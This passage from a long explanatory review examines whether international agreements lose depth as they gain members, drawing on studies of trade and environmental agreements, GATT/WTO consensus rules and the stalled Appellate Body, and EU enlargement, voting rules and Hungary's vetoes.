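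Baccini and colleagues were mainly interested in escape clauses, which let a government suspend its commitments, for instance when imports surge. Deep agreements had many more of them. Going from the shallowest agreement to the deepest raised the probability of having all four clauses the researchers counted by 63 percentage points and lengthened the period for phasing in tariff cuts by about eight years. Members of a deep trade agreement may therefore be less tightly bound than a list of its commitments suggests.

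When Baccini and colleagues accounted for depth and other differences between agreements, they found almost no relationship between the number of members and the number of escape clauses. If escape clauses were what allowed large groups to agree on deep terms, larger agreements should have had more of them. Governments seem to add these clauses because of how much an agreement demands, whatever its size.

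### First agreements and follow-up agreements

Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a tradeoff between breadth and depth should appear when several states make their first trade agreement together, because a larger group has more varied preferences. It should be absent from follow-up agreements, because members have learned from the first one and can cooperate more deeply. They also expect no tradeoff when a regional bloc negotiates with an outside country, because the bloc's institutions narrow the differences among its members and so make the talks resemble those between two states. Their test on 234 trade agreements supported these expectations.

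The result for first agreements gives committed states a reason to start small, since inviting many states to the first negotiation is likely to produce a shallow agreement. The result for follow-up agreements weakens that reason, because if a large group can follow a modest first agreement with a deep second one, starting wide may only delay the deep agreement. A follow-up agreement can also avoid the lag that a two-thirds rule causes, because its signatories can write new terms without amending the old ones.

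But the large groups that reach a second agreement are probably those whose members already wanted similar things, since a large group whose first agreement worked badly may never try to write another. That alone could make the tradeoff between breadth and depth disappear from follow-up agreements, even if states had learned nothing from the first. The tradeoff would also disappear if reluctant states dropped out between the two agreements.

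Chacha and Nussipov test whether the stage of negotiation matters, which is only part of the claim about sequence. A follow-up agreement among ten states might come from a group that began with three and grew, or from one that had ten members from the start. Under the 1998 argument, the first group should have the deeper agreement. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of group at the same stage and size.

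### How 647 environmental agreements grew

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, published in a journal in 2025, examines whether agreements gain rules and members together by counting amendments and accessions up to 2015 for agreements made since 1945. In the conference draft, each additional restrictive trade provision was associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more accessions. Provisions that encouraged trade had no significant association with either.

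To check what amendments do, the researchers read a random sample of 183. They judged that 60 percent clearly improved environmental governance, another 30 percent probably did, and 2 percent reduced protection. "Improved" includes strengthening an agreement's institutions as well as tightening its limits. Some of these improvements may have required little of members.

Agreements with more restrictions went on to attract more new members. Most of these restrictions applied to the members themselves. While 618 agreements restricted the extraction of natural resources, only 23 regulated imports from non-members and 32 regulated exports to them. This makes the finding weaker evidence that trade penalties bring outsiders in, but more relevant to the tradeoff between breadth and depth.

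Each additional amendment to an agreement was associated with about 4 percent more accessions, even after controlling for the agreement's trade provisions, length and age. This gives no sign that agreements in general had to stop deepening to gain members. However, a few active agreements on prominent problems could account for much of the pattern, since governments might be keen both to join and to revise them.

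In the same draft, each additional founder was associated with about 9 percent more later accessions and 6 percent more amendments, although these differences were smaller for larger founding groups. Agreements that started small therefore tended to gain fewer members and amendments, which is discouraging for founders who expect a small agreement to grow by itself.

This is an unfair test of the 1998 claim because many small agreements were never meant to grow. Of the 647 agreements, 86 dealt with fresh water and 108 with fisheries. Countries that share a river have no reason to invite one that lies elsewhere. Sequential construction applies only where the founders hope for a large membership. A better test would include only agreements on problems that concern many states, and compare agreements that began with a few of those states to agreements that began with most of them.

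The draft also roughly tests Gilligan's prediction that agreements will be broader if members' commitments can differ. Agreements that gave developing countries different terms gained about twice as many new members as those that did not, and 2.7 times as many amendments. The direction fits his theory, but the 95 percent interval for new members includes no difference. Negotiators are also more likely to offer separate terms in treaties intended for the whole world, which have more potential members.

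New members may not always want weaker terms. In *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, Böhmelt (2026) argues that poorer countries often have good reasons to support amendments that strengthen environmental commitments. He expects less support from those that depend heavily on trade and on environmentally damaging exports. In the 1998 model, by contrast, each new entrant is more reluctant than the existing members. If Böhmelt is right, some countries that join late because they lack money or administrative capacity could help deepen an agreement, and founders would gain nothing by keeping them out until their preferences changed.

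Total counts of amendments and accessions cannot show which came first. An agreement that deepened while it was small and then attracted members, as the 1998 argument recommends, can end with the same totals as one that gained members first and deepened afterwards. Telling the two apart requires following an agreement year by year and measuring how its effect on members changes as others join.

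## Whether trade bodies run by consensus lost depth as they grew

David Bearce and Cody Eldredge followed the world trade system in this way in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, published in *Political Research Quarterly*. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now has 166 members, replaced it in 1995. Bearce and Eldredge argue that each institution had less effect on trade as more countries joined, and they mainly blame deciding by consensus.

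The 1947 agreement allowed majority votes, but members soon made a habit of acting only when nobody objected. The WTO's founding agreement made this practice part of its rules.

Under the 1998 model, consensus should have protected the system's depth, because reluctant newcomers cannot relax terms that every member must agree to change. The tariff ceilings roughly followed this pattern. But governments can also protect domestic firms with subsidies, anti-dumping duties or product standards that foreign firms find hard to meet. Limiting these required new rules, which any newcomer could block. A member could therefore keep its tariff promises and still take back part of its concessions.

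Even a small chance of a veto by each member can make agreement unlikely in a large group. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. A group of 23 would then accept the proposal 79 percent of the time, and a group of 166 only 19 percent. Real objections are not independent, since allies object together and small states often give way under pressure, so the actual drop is probably less steep.

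### From the first tariff cuts to Yaoundé

Members made large tariff cuts in the first GATT negotiation, in 1947. The next four rounds produced much smaller cuts and no real progress on other barriers, while membership grew to about 40. Growth was not the only reason, because tariffs were very high after the war and governments could make the easy cuts first. But by 1983 Thomas Graham complained in *Foreign Policy* that a GATT of 88 members was harder to manage than the one that 24 mostly like-minded governments had drawn up.

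The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, is the main counterexample. It created the WTO and extended trade rules to services and patents, even though about a hundred governments took part. Richard Steinberg, a legal scholar whose work Bearce and Eldredge draw on, attributes the result to American and European power. The United States and the European Community left the old GATT for the new organisation, so any government that refused the new rules would have lost guaranteed access to the two largest markets. A large consensus body can therefore deepen if its strongest members can make refusal damaging enough.

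The Doha Round began in 2001 on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and WTO members never completed it. Glauber, in *State of the Agricultural Negotiations and Prospects for Progress at MC14*, describes farm trade talks as largely stalemated since July 2008. The exceptions are a few narrower decisions, such as one on export competition in 2015. On 30 November 2026 the WTO's director-general was still warning that progress was too slow in every area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

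At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, members even lost an existing commitment. Since 1998 they had repeatedly renewed a ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a long extension and Brazil would accept only about two years. They reached no compromise, so the ban expired. Because renewal required consensus, any member could end the ban by refusing to extend it, whereas a permanent rule would have stayed in force unless all members agreed to change it.

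The conference also failed to bring a finished agreement on investment procedures into the WTO. Financial Afrik (2026) counted 129 members in favour. Two years earlier, India and South Africa had blocked a version with 125 supporters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *WTO Members Kick Can Down Road Again*. Both counts exceed the 111 votes that a two-thirds rule would have required. The supporters planned to bind only themselves, but a committed group cannot go first inside the WTO without every member's consent, because even voluntary agreements need it to be added to the organisation's rules.

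### A court without judges

Consensus also affected enforcement. Under the GATT, a government that suspected a violation could ask for an expert panel to examine it. The panel's report took effect only if all members adopted it, including the government that had lost. Losing governments often blocked reports, and some defendants delayed the panel's appointment. Panels responded by avoiding controversial questions. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found that when panels ruled for the complaining country, defendants complied fully in only two-fifths of cases and did nothing in nearly a third.

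However, the loser's veto would have existed even in a GATT of ten members. Growth did not create the veto but increased the number of governments that could break the rules and then use it.

The WTO reversed the procedure in 1995. A panel report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This stopped losing governments from blocking reports, but it also encouraged a growing membership to bring more cases and appeal more of them, which overloaded the system. Appeals went to a new Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom must hear each case. Members appoint the judges by consensus, and the United States has refused to fill vacancies. One judge remained in December 2019, and there have been none since late 2020. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which prevents the ruling from taking effect and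 in practice restores the loser's veto.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its appeals court. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States refused again, arguing that the judges had created obligations its government never accepted. At the same meeting the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. Under WTO rules it can delay the panel this way only once, but if the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal to a court that has no judges to hear the case.

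This case fits the argument about growth poorly. The United States was a founder of both institutions and would have had the same veto in a much smaller WTO. The 1998 model assumes that trouble comes from late, reluctant entrants, but here a founder's preferences moved away from deeper cooperation. Nearly four-fifths of the members support the proposal to appoint judges, so a two-thirds rule would let them do it, but they could not make the United States obey the resulting rulings.

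Some members have partly worked around the problem by joining an interim arrangement that sends appeals between participants to arbitration. The group is smaller than the WTO and has stronger enforcement among its members, but it cannot bind the United States, which has stayed out.

Members look unlikely to change the decision rule. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), they broadly agree on keeping consensus but disagree about most other aspects of reform. The current talks cover ways for part of the membership to proceed without the rest, with a target of some outcome at the next ministerial conference in 2028. But Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) suggests that members are just keeping the discussion going until politics allows more.

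### How much members traded as others joined

To measure the effect of membership growth, Bearce and Eldredge used a gravity model with 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012. Each observation is one country's imports from another in one year. The model removes constant influences such as distance. It also gives every importer and exporter a separate baseline for each year, which removes the influence of recessions and economic growth. The model allows the effect of joint membership to change as the number of members grows.

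In the published article, joint GATT membership had an effect of 0.19 in log terms, or about 21 percent more trade, when there were ten members. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero beyond about 60 members, a size the GATT reached around 1964. For the WTO, the effect was 0.40, or about 49 percent more trade, with 98 members in 1995. It was indistinguishable from zero near 148 members, which the WTO had by 2005. The 2021 draft gave almost the same starting effects, 0.18 for the GATT and 0.39 for the WTO.

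The WTO's starting figure is somewhat uncertain because it doesn't match the coefficients printed in the draft. Those imply an effect of about 0.67 with 98 members, or 95 percent more trade, and the draft does not explain the difference. With either figure, the effect is large at first and small by 148 members.

With 60 GATT members, the draft's coefficients still imply about 9 percent more trade, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is "indistinguishable from zero." The draft's main model also cannot rule out that the GATT's effect stayed constant as membership grew. The evidence of a decline is somewhat stronger when the model uses only the GATT years.

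Bearce and Eldredge repeated the test with two other methods, which the published article moved to an online appendix. Poisson estimation keeps pairs of countries that trade little or nothing, which the main method drops, and gives more weight to large trade flows. The second method uses a different dataset and a less demanding set of baselines.

| Method | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 21 percent more trade with 10 members, no clear effect beyond about 60 | 49 percent more trade with 98 members, no clear effect near 148 |
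| Poisson estimation | No clear effect at any size, so no decline | More trade with fewer than about 125 members, no clear effect above that |
| Less demanding baselines | About 125 percent more trade at its smallest, then a smaller but still clear effect | More trade at its smallest, no clear effect from about 134 members |

The decline therefore appears under all three methods for the WTO, but under only two for the GATT.

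Membership rises in most years, so anything else that changed over time could produce the same pattern. The published article checks this by letting each institution's effect also vary with its age. The decline linked to GATT membership then strengthens, while the one linked to WTO membership weakens but remains statistically significant. This check removes only a smooth trend. The early WTO years are a particular problem because many GATT members ratified the new agreement late, and membership did not return to its 1994 level until 1997. Part of the WTO's measured growth from 98 members was therefore the return of countries that had already held a veto in the GATT.

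A falling average can also hide steady cooperation among the founders. Suppose ten founders trade 20 percent more with one another because of an agreement, and 50 countries then join without changing their own trade or the founders'. The founders make up 45 pairs, but the enlarged agreement has 1,770, so the average effect across all pairs falls from 20 percent to about 0.5 percent. Testing whether newcomers made the founders cooperate less would require separate estimates for the founders.

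### Why the GATT is a poor test of starting small

Gilligan cites the GATT's creation as a case in which nobody debated breadth versus depth. The United States and its partners invited a wide range of states, and none of the main founders tried to exclude a country for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist countries, was an early member. The 23 governments that negotiated the agreement represented about 60 percent of the world's market economies and a much larger share of its trade.

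The founders could do this because each country negotiated its own tariff ceilings. A high Indian tariff did not oblige Belgium to raise its own, so Gilligan's argument about differentiated commitments applies. It applies less well to rules that all members share, such as the procedure for settling disputes, because a member that blocks the procedure blocks it for all 166 members.

Much of the GATT's later growth came from decolonisation. A former ruler could sponsor a newly independent country, which then entered without the tariff bargaining that other applicants faced. These countries joined when they became independent, whether or not their governments favoured freer trade. So the GATT neither began with a small group chosen for its commitment nor admitted later members in order of theirs. The GATT's declining effect on trade, if real, is therefore not evidence that sequential construction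 fails. The decline may even support the 1998 advice to control the order of entry, though nobody can observe how a more selective GATT would have developed.

The WTO is a somewhat better test, since later applicants had to negotiate their entry and terms have tended to become stricter. Under the 1998 argument, this should have helped preserve depth, yet the WTO has had the more consistent decline. That is evidence against relying on strict admission alone. But the WTO started with 98 members, so it cannot show what would have happened to an organisation with a small and committed founding group.

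States that want freer trade than the whole membership will accept have increasingly turned to regional agreements. The United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers key outcomes from the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* counts 380 regional trade agreements in force in January 2026, up from 283 in 2016. In Bearce and Eldredge's main model, sharing a preferential agreement raises trade by about 51 percent on average, compared with 7 percent for the GATT and 15 percent for the WTO. Governments seek such agreements with countries whose trade they already expect to grow, which probably explains some of the gap.

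### What rivals still gain from a tariff agreement

A large trade body that fails to agree on subsidies and product standards loses less if it does not need common rules on them. Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026) argue in *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* that it may not need them, even when its leading members are rivals. Under "shallow integration", governments bargain over tariffs and other border measures, and each sets its own domestic policy. Such an agreement can still be deep in the 1996 sense if it makes governments cut tariffs they would otherwise have kept.

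Their model has two countries, each of which sets a tariff and a domestic standard. A government cares about its own country's welfare, W, and about its lead over the rival, whose welfare is W*. Its objective is

G = W + ρ(W − W*)

where ρ measures the strength of the rivalry. The other government has a matching objective. Without an agreement, rivalry makes both sides restrict trade more, because hurting the rival now counts as a benefit.

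Rivalry does not change which combinations of policies are efficient. A change that makes both countries better off by the same amount leaves the gap between them as it was and raises both governments' objectives, so even rival governments have reason to make it. For example, with ρ at 0.5 and both countries at a welfare of 10, each government's objective is 10. If welfare in both countries rises to 12, so does each objective.

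The model also shows that without an agreement, the two governments go wrong only in how much they trade. Each already chooses a sensible mix of tariff and standard for any given level of imports. They can therefore negotiate over tariffs until trade reaches an efficient level, then leave each other free to change domestic standards, as long as the changes do not reduce the market access they promised. *A Deep Case for Shallow Integration* (Becko and Costinot, 2026) extends this reasoning to harms that do not work through prices, such as climate damage, by treating them as additional goods with a price.

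Other parts of the trade system work less well under rivalry. According to *Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2024), governments may need to relax both reciprocity, the exchange of equivalent concessions, and the rule that a member must offer all other members the same tariff. Even so, cooperation stops being worthwhile only if a government cares about its lead over rivals and not at all about its own country's welfare.

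The model has only two countries, so it cannot show how many members a trade body should have or how they should vote. It does suggest that failing to agree on new rules for domestic policy matters less than failing to enforce old promises. A government that is free to choose its standards can use them to keep out imports it has agreed to admit, so its partners need a way to challenge it. The empty Appellate Body is therefore a more serious problem for shallow integration than the unfinished Doha Round.

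## Widening and deepening in the European Union

The European Union fits sequential construction better than the world trade system does. Six states founded it, and later applicants had to accept the rules already in force. Membership has more than quadrupled while governments have kept giving EU institutions new powers.

| Year | Members | Who joined or left | Major treaties and majority voting around that time |
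|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | Founders: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, West Germany | The Treaty of Rome planned more majority voting from 1966, but France resisted and governments kept an informal veto |
| 1973 | 9 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland joined | No major extension |
| 1981 | 10 | Greece joined | No major extension |
| 1986 | 12 | Portugal, Spain joined | Single European Act (1987): majority voting on most rules for the single market |
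| 1995 | 15 | Austria, Finland, Sweden joined | Maastricht (1993): plan for a single currency. Amsterdam (1999): some further majority voting |
| 2004 | 25 | Ten states joined, eight of them formerly communist | Nice (2003): new vote weights and more majority voting, agreed before the enlargement |
| 2007 | 27 | Bulgaria, Romania joined | Lisbon (2009): majority voting on much of policing and criminal justice |
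| 2013 | 28 | Croatia joined | None |
| 2020 | 27 | Britain left | None |

In this debate, "widening" means admitting new members and "deepening" usually means moving powers from national governments to common institutions. *Towards a theoretical link between EU widening and deepening* (Umbach and Hofmann, 2009) defines the terms in roughly this way and treats a wider scope separately, as "broadening". Deepening here differs slightly from depth in the 1996 sense. Majority voting, for example, makes deeper laws easier to pass, but it changes nothing until members pass them and governments comply.

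The Union of 27 requires more of its members than the Community of six did, so growth does not always stop an agreement from deepening. But there is no Union that started large to compare it with, and the 1998 estimates of European trade have the same limitation.

### How closely the Union followed the sequence

The founders of the European Community selected members for their commitment to integration. In 1950 France asked governments to accept the principle of a supranational authority before they joined the talks on coal and steel that led to the Community, and Britain refused. President de Gaulle blocked Britain's later applications in 1963 and 1967, partly because he doubted that Britain would accept the Community's terms.

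Other states joined late for reasons unrelated to their views on integration. Greece, Portugal and Spain had dictatorships until the mid-1970s, and Soviet power kept central Europe out until 1989. Some of these countries were keener on integration when they joined than Britain or Denmark had been. States therefore joined only partly in order of commitment, the sequence recommended in the 1998 argument.

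Under the model, voting should be by majority while preferences converge and by a stricter rule afterwards. The Community followed almost the reverse order. France boycotted meetings for about seven months in 1965 and 1966 to resist majority voting, and governments then settled most important questions by consensus for two decades. They turned to majority voting on a large scale only when the Community had twelve members.

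Three late entrants, Britain, Denmark and Greece, tried to stop that change. At a summit in Milan in June 1985, Italy's prime minister called a vote on whether to open the treaty negotiations that produced the Single European Act, and they lost by seven to three. A simple majority could open the talks but could not adopt a new treaty, and all three countries eventually ratified the act. The British government disliked giving up vetoes but badly wanted a single market, which it could not get while any member could veto a product rule.

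Majority voting might then have allowed newcomers to relax the founders' rules, as they do in the 1998 model. One obstacle is that normally only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose an EU law, and member governments need unanimity to amend a proposal against its wishes. In the model, any member may propose a shallower treaty, so the model underestimates how well such rules can protect existing terms.

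Founding members have also pushed to relax rules. In 2025 the leaders of France and Germany called for scrapping a law, adopted by the Union only a year earlier, on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains.

### What more members do to a vote

The usual objection to enlargement is that more members bring more vetoes and more varied preferences. Even under majority voting, adding members can make decisions harder. The economists Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén measured this by counting how many of the possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a law.

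Six members, each voting yes or no, can produce 64 combinations of votes. In 1958 France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, and only 14 of the 64 combinations reach that total. The next table repeats the calculation for later memberships.

| Members | Main requirement for a decision | Share of combinations that pass |
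|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 of 17 votes | 21.9% |
| 9 | 41 of 58 votes | 14.6% |
| 10 | 45 of 63 votes | 13.7% |
| 12 | 54 of 76 votes | 9.8% |
| 15 | 62 of 87 votes | 7.8% |
| 27, Nice rules | 255 of 345 votes | About 2% |
| 27, Lisbon rules | 15 states with 65% of the population | About 13% |

The share fell at every enlargement, although the required majority stayed close to 71 percent of the votes until 2004. The Lisbon rules, which governments began to use in 2014, brought the share back almost to its level with ten members. A change in the voting rule can therefore offset the effect of a large increase in membership, if members can agree on the change.

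The measure assumes that governments vote at random. If they did, fifteen governments would all vote yes about once in 33,000 decisions. But Dorothee Heisenberg found that the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws, decided by consensus about 81 percent of the time between 1994 and 2002. Governments bargain until nearly everyone can accept a text, so the voting rule mainly affects how much they must concede to the last few to agree.

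### Law-making before and after 2004

The 2004 enlargement was the largest test, because it added ten members on one day. *Too big to run?* (Hertz and Leuffen 2011) followed EU laws from proposal to adoption between 1976 and 2006 and found that decisions took longer as membership grew. Its data end two years after the 2004 enlargement, so most of its evidence comes from earlier enlargements.

Toshkov (2017) examined a longer period in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity of the European Union* and found little sign that the enlargement had lastingly reduced the number of laws or delayed their adoption. Both results can be right if a larger membership slows decisions, other things being equal, but the EU's institutions found ways to compensate.

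The European Parliament and the Council began to settle more of their joint laws at first reading, the earliest stage. The share rose from less than a third in the parliamentary term that ended in 2004 to about 72 percent in the next term. These later agreements usually came after informal talks among a few negotiators, which saved time but gave most governments and members of parliament less chance to follow the bargaining.

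Simple comparisons of the months before and after May 2004 can also mislead. In *If Things Can Only Get Worse* (2010), Leuffen and Hertz found that governments passed more laws ahead of enlargements they expected to make agreement harder. A fall in lawmaking after enlargement could partly reflect that rush. Such a rush would also mean that the prospect of widening caused some deepening before any new member joined.

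Robert Thomson and his colleagues used interviews with officials who had worked on the laws to study what governments wanted on 331 disputed points in 125 proposals from before and after the enlargement. After 2004 the newcomers often took positions different from both the northern and the southern members, but governments that opposed each other on one law were often allies on the next. The newcomers therefore did not form a united, reluctant bloc that would have shifted every decision in the same direction.

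*After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that the eight formerly communist countries that joined in 2004 complied with EU law better than nearly all the older members during their first four years. The Union had trained their administrations for years to meet its entry requirements, and the habits this formed seem to have lasted at least for a while. Sedelmeier's measures mostly cover ordinary EU laws, and a government can comply with those while weakening its courts or restricting the press.

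None of these studies measures depth directly. A count of laws passed gives a minor rule the same weight as a demanding law. The Commission may also withhold proposals it expects governments to reject, and the laws it does propose would then pass as quickly as before. The evidence is good enough to reject predictions of paralysis, but it cannot show how ambitious a smaller Union would have been.

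### Why enlargement may lead to more integration

Robert Pahre argued in *Wider and Deeper* (1995) that enlargement raises members' demand for integration. Product standards show one way this could happen. If six countries have different standards, they need 15 separate arrangements to recognise one another's goods pair by pair. Twenty-seven countries need 351. A common rule saves far more work in the larger group, so members may want one even if it is harder to negotiate.

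Higher demand does not guarantee an agreement, because each new member is another government that must be satisfied. Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014), in *Wider and deeper?*, argue that the effect depends on where the newcomer stands relative to existing members. Suppose members who decide by unanimity have ideal points between 10 and 30. A newcomer at 20 adds no obstacle, because any change acceptable to the members at 10 and 30 will also suit it. A newcomer at 40 does add an obstacle and is, in the terms of the 1998 model, a reluctant entrant that could cause deadlock.

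But even that deadlock may later deepen integration. According to Kelemen and colleagues, it can lead members to change the institutions, as they did when they extended majority voting. It also gives the Commission and the European Court of Justice more room to act. Governments can overturn the Court's reading of an EU law only by passing another law, and its reading of a treaty only by amending the treaty, which every member must ratify. Both become harder as the number of governments grows.

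A 1979 ruling illustrates the Court's part. Germany had banned the sale of a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less than the 25 percent alcohol that German law required. Governments could have written a common standard for liqueurs, but that required unanimity, and such talks often took years. The Court held that Germany had to admit products lawfully sold in another member state unless it had a good reason to refuse. The Commission turned this principle into a general strategy for opening markets. But the case is better evidence that deadlock increases judicial power than that enlargement causes deadlock, because the Community then had only nine members and its main problem was the unanimity rule.

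Preparing for enlargement can also extend the Commission's powers. Eva Heidbreder's *Why widening makes deepening*, published in *The European Union* (2014), a journal issue on this debate, traces how governments gave the Commission new tasks to prepare applicants for entry. These tasks covered areas such as nuclear safety and the quality of public administration in the applicant countries. Some of these powers outlasted the enlargement, although governments had not planned to deepen integration in those fields.

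### How deeper integration draws outsiders in

Baldwin's *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993) explains how deepening leads to widening. When members remove barriers among themselves, firms outside lose business to competitors inside and press their own governments to join. Each new member enlarges the market and increases the losses from staying out, so more countries apply. This continues until the only countries left outside are those whose objections to membership outweigh their fear of exclusion.

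The single market plan of 1985 seems to have had this effect on the countries of EFTA, the Community's looser rival. Austria applied for membership in 1989, Sweden in 1991, and Finland, Norway and Switzerland in 1992. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995. The collapse of the Soviet Union is an alternative explanation, since it allowed those three to join without giving up as much of their neutrality. But that does not explain why Norway, a NATO member, also applied.

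In Baldwin's theory, unlike in the 1998 model, states may want no more integration than before and join only because others have gone ahead without them. A founding group that relies on this pressure can grow faster, but it will admit less committed states. Sweden, for example, joined an agreement that included a plan for a common currency, but its voters rejected the euro in 2003.

Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1994, but Norway still takes part in the single market, along with Iceland and Liechtenstein. The three countries adopt most single market laws but have no vote on them, an arrangement that has lasted for more than thirty years. All three could have chosen full membership with votes, so their case does not show that states would accept entry without votes if the members offered nothing else.

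### When some members go further than others

The Union does not hold all its members to the same commitments, a practice known as differentiated integration. The euro is the main example. Countries must pass tests on inflation, interest rates, public finances and exchange rates before they can adopt it. Denmark has a legal exemption, while Sweden avoids the euro without one by staying out of the exchange-rate system that a country must join first.

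Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and it could not take effect without Denmark's ratification. Governments then exempted Denmark from the planned single currency and several other policies, and Danish voters approved the treaty in 1993. The exemption allowed the other members to proceed, as differentiated commitments are meant to do in theory. It worked because the other members could share a currency without Denmark.

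Euro members have since gone further among themselves. In 2011 Britain vetoed an EU treaty change meant to tighten budget rules, so 25 of the EU's 27 members at the time signed a separate treaty the next year. A veto gives a state less power if the other states can act without that state.

The euro's founding members also prepared to lose some influence as more countries joined. In 2003, a year before the EU's big enlargement, governments agreed that no more than 15 governors of national central banks would vote on monetary policy at one time. The rule was easier to settle before the new members could vote on it. Every governor had a vote until the limit took effect in 2015. Governors from the five largest economies now share four votes, and the other sixteen share eleven, so even Germany's governor no longer votes at every meeting.

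*Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (2014), by Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen, finds two patterns in how such differences arise. Those that begin when a country joins mostly concern money and market competition, and they usually expire. Treaty revisions lead to differences that tend to last and mostly reflect concern about national sovereignty. The countries that seek these lasting differences are often wealthy and have voters who are suspicious of integration.

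Many of the temporary differences protected existing members from the newcomers. After 2004 Germany and Austria restricted workers from eight of the new member states for the full seven years the accession treaty allowed. EU direct payments to farmers in the new states started at 25 percent of the normal rate. The newcomers had to accept worse terms because they were eager to join, whereas in Gilligan's theory a reluctant newcomer receives easier terms so that it will join.

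Exemptions do not always keep a reluctant member content. Britain left the EU even though it had stayed out of the euro and the Schengen area, which has no routine internal border checks, and could choose which laws on policing and justice to join. Denmark, by contrast, gave up its defence exemption in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Members whose commitment falls after entry

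In the 1998 model, states' preferences only move towards deeper cooperation, so no state that meets the entry standard later comes to want less.

The example of fifteen states deciding by two-thirds shows the effect of such a change. The treaty had settled at state 6's ideal point because only nine states, 7 to 15, wanted it shallower, and they needed ten votes. If state 3, one of the founders, came to want the shallowest terms of all, it would supply the tenth vote, and the treaty would move to state 7's ideal point. If state 12 became more reluctant instead, the treaty would not move, because that state was already voting for shallower terms.

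If decisions had to be unanimous, neither state could loosen the existing treaty by changing its mind, but either could block new rules and renewals, as WTO members can. A strict rule that keeps new entrants from making an agreement shallower can therefore also let one disaffected member obstruct the others.

Hungary is the clearest case of a member changing course after joining. In its 2003 referendum, 84 percent of voters favoured joining the Union, though fewer than half the electorate took part. Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, and his government weakened the independence of the courts and the media. It later delayed or blocked decisions on sanctions against Russia and on aid to Ukraine. Hungary's accession terms gave the other members no way to return it to candidate status.

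The treaty lets members suspend a state's voting rights for serious breaches of the Union's values, but all the others must first agree that there is a breach, so Hungary and Poland were able to protect each other for years. Financial pressure was easier to apply because it needed only a qualified majority, and in late 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million for failing to comply with a ruling on asylum, plus €1 million for each further day it did not comply.

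Governments also looked for ways around the veto. In December 2023, Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Two years later, governments used an emergency economic power to freeze Russia's central bank reserves by majority vote and without an end date. Until then, the freeze had depended on sanctions that all members had to renew every six months. Each method dealt with a single case, and the second stretched a power meant for economic emergencies.

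Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026 and brought Péter Magyar to power. Talks with Ukraine and Moldova opened on 15 June. *With EU Door Finally Open* (Jozwiak) describes the change of government as removing the last hurdle. But the new government had bargained for its consent. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) reports that it secured recognition of its concerns about the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority.

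Accession talks cover 33 subjects, called chapters, grouped into six clusters. Later in June, *Magyarország megakadályozta, hogy az EU egységes álláspontot rögzítsen Ukrajna csatlakozásáról* (Inkei, 2026) reported that Hungary had stopped the members from recording a joint position on Ukraine's accession and opposed opening all six clusters. In October, Hungary dropped its opposition to opening two of them, and *EU opens accession negotiations with Ukraine* (Council of the EU, 2026) confirms that talks on the internal market and on competitiveness began on 13 October. That brought the number of chapters under negotiation to 24, according to *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (The New Union Post, 2026).

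Hungary then refused to open the last two clusters, which include farming and regional aid. *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026) links the October concession to changes in Ukraine's rules on minority languages. By late November the remaining clusters also seemed close to opening.

After the election, Magyar's government was more cooperative with the Union in general, but it still used the veto over a particular dispute with a neighbour. A single measure of commitment would therefore overstate how much Hungary's behaviour changed. Not all of the earlier obstruction can be attributed to one leader, and future Hungarian governments may behave differently from the present one.

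### Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans

The Union now has to decide whether to grow beyond thirty members. Montenegro is the most advanced candidate. The European Commission noted in November 2025 that Montenegro aimed to finish its accession talks in 2026 and Albania in 2027. Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and North Macedonia are further behind. Five members do not recognise Kosovo as a state.

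North Macedonia, a candidate since 2005, shows how vetoes can hold up accession for reasons that have little to do with depth. Greece blocked it for years over the country's name, and after they settled that dispute, Bulgaria blocked it over history and language. France, a founding member, also held it back in 2019 to get the accession process reformed first. The 1998 model places states on a single line, so it does not capture disputes between neighbours such as those with Greece and Bulgaria.

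France, Germany and the Netherlands are wary of rapid enlargement. According to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026), they fear that a new member could change its government and then block common policies, as Hungary did under Orbán. No entry test can settle this concern, because it depends on what an applicant might want in fifteen years.

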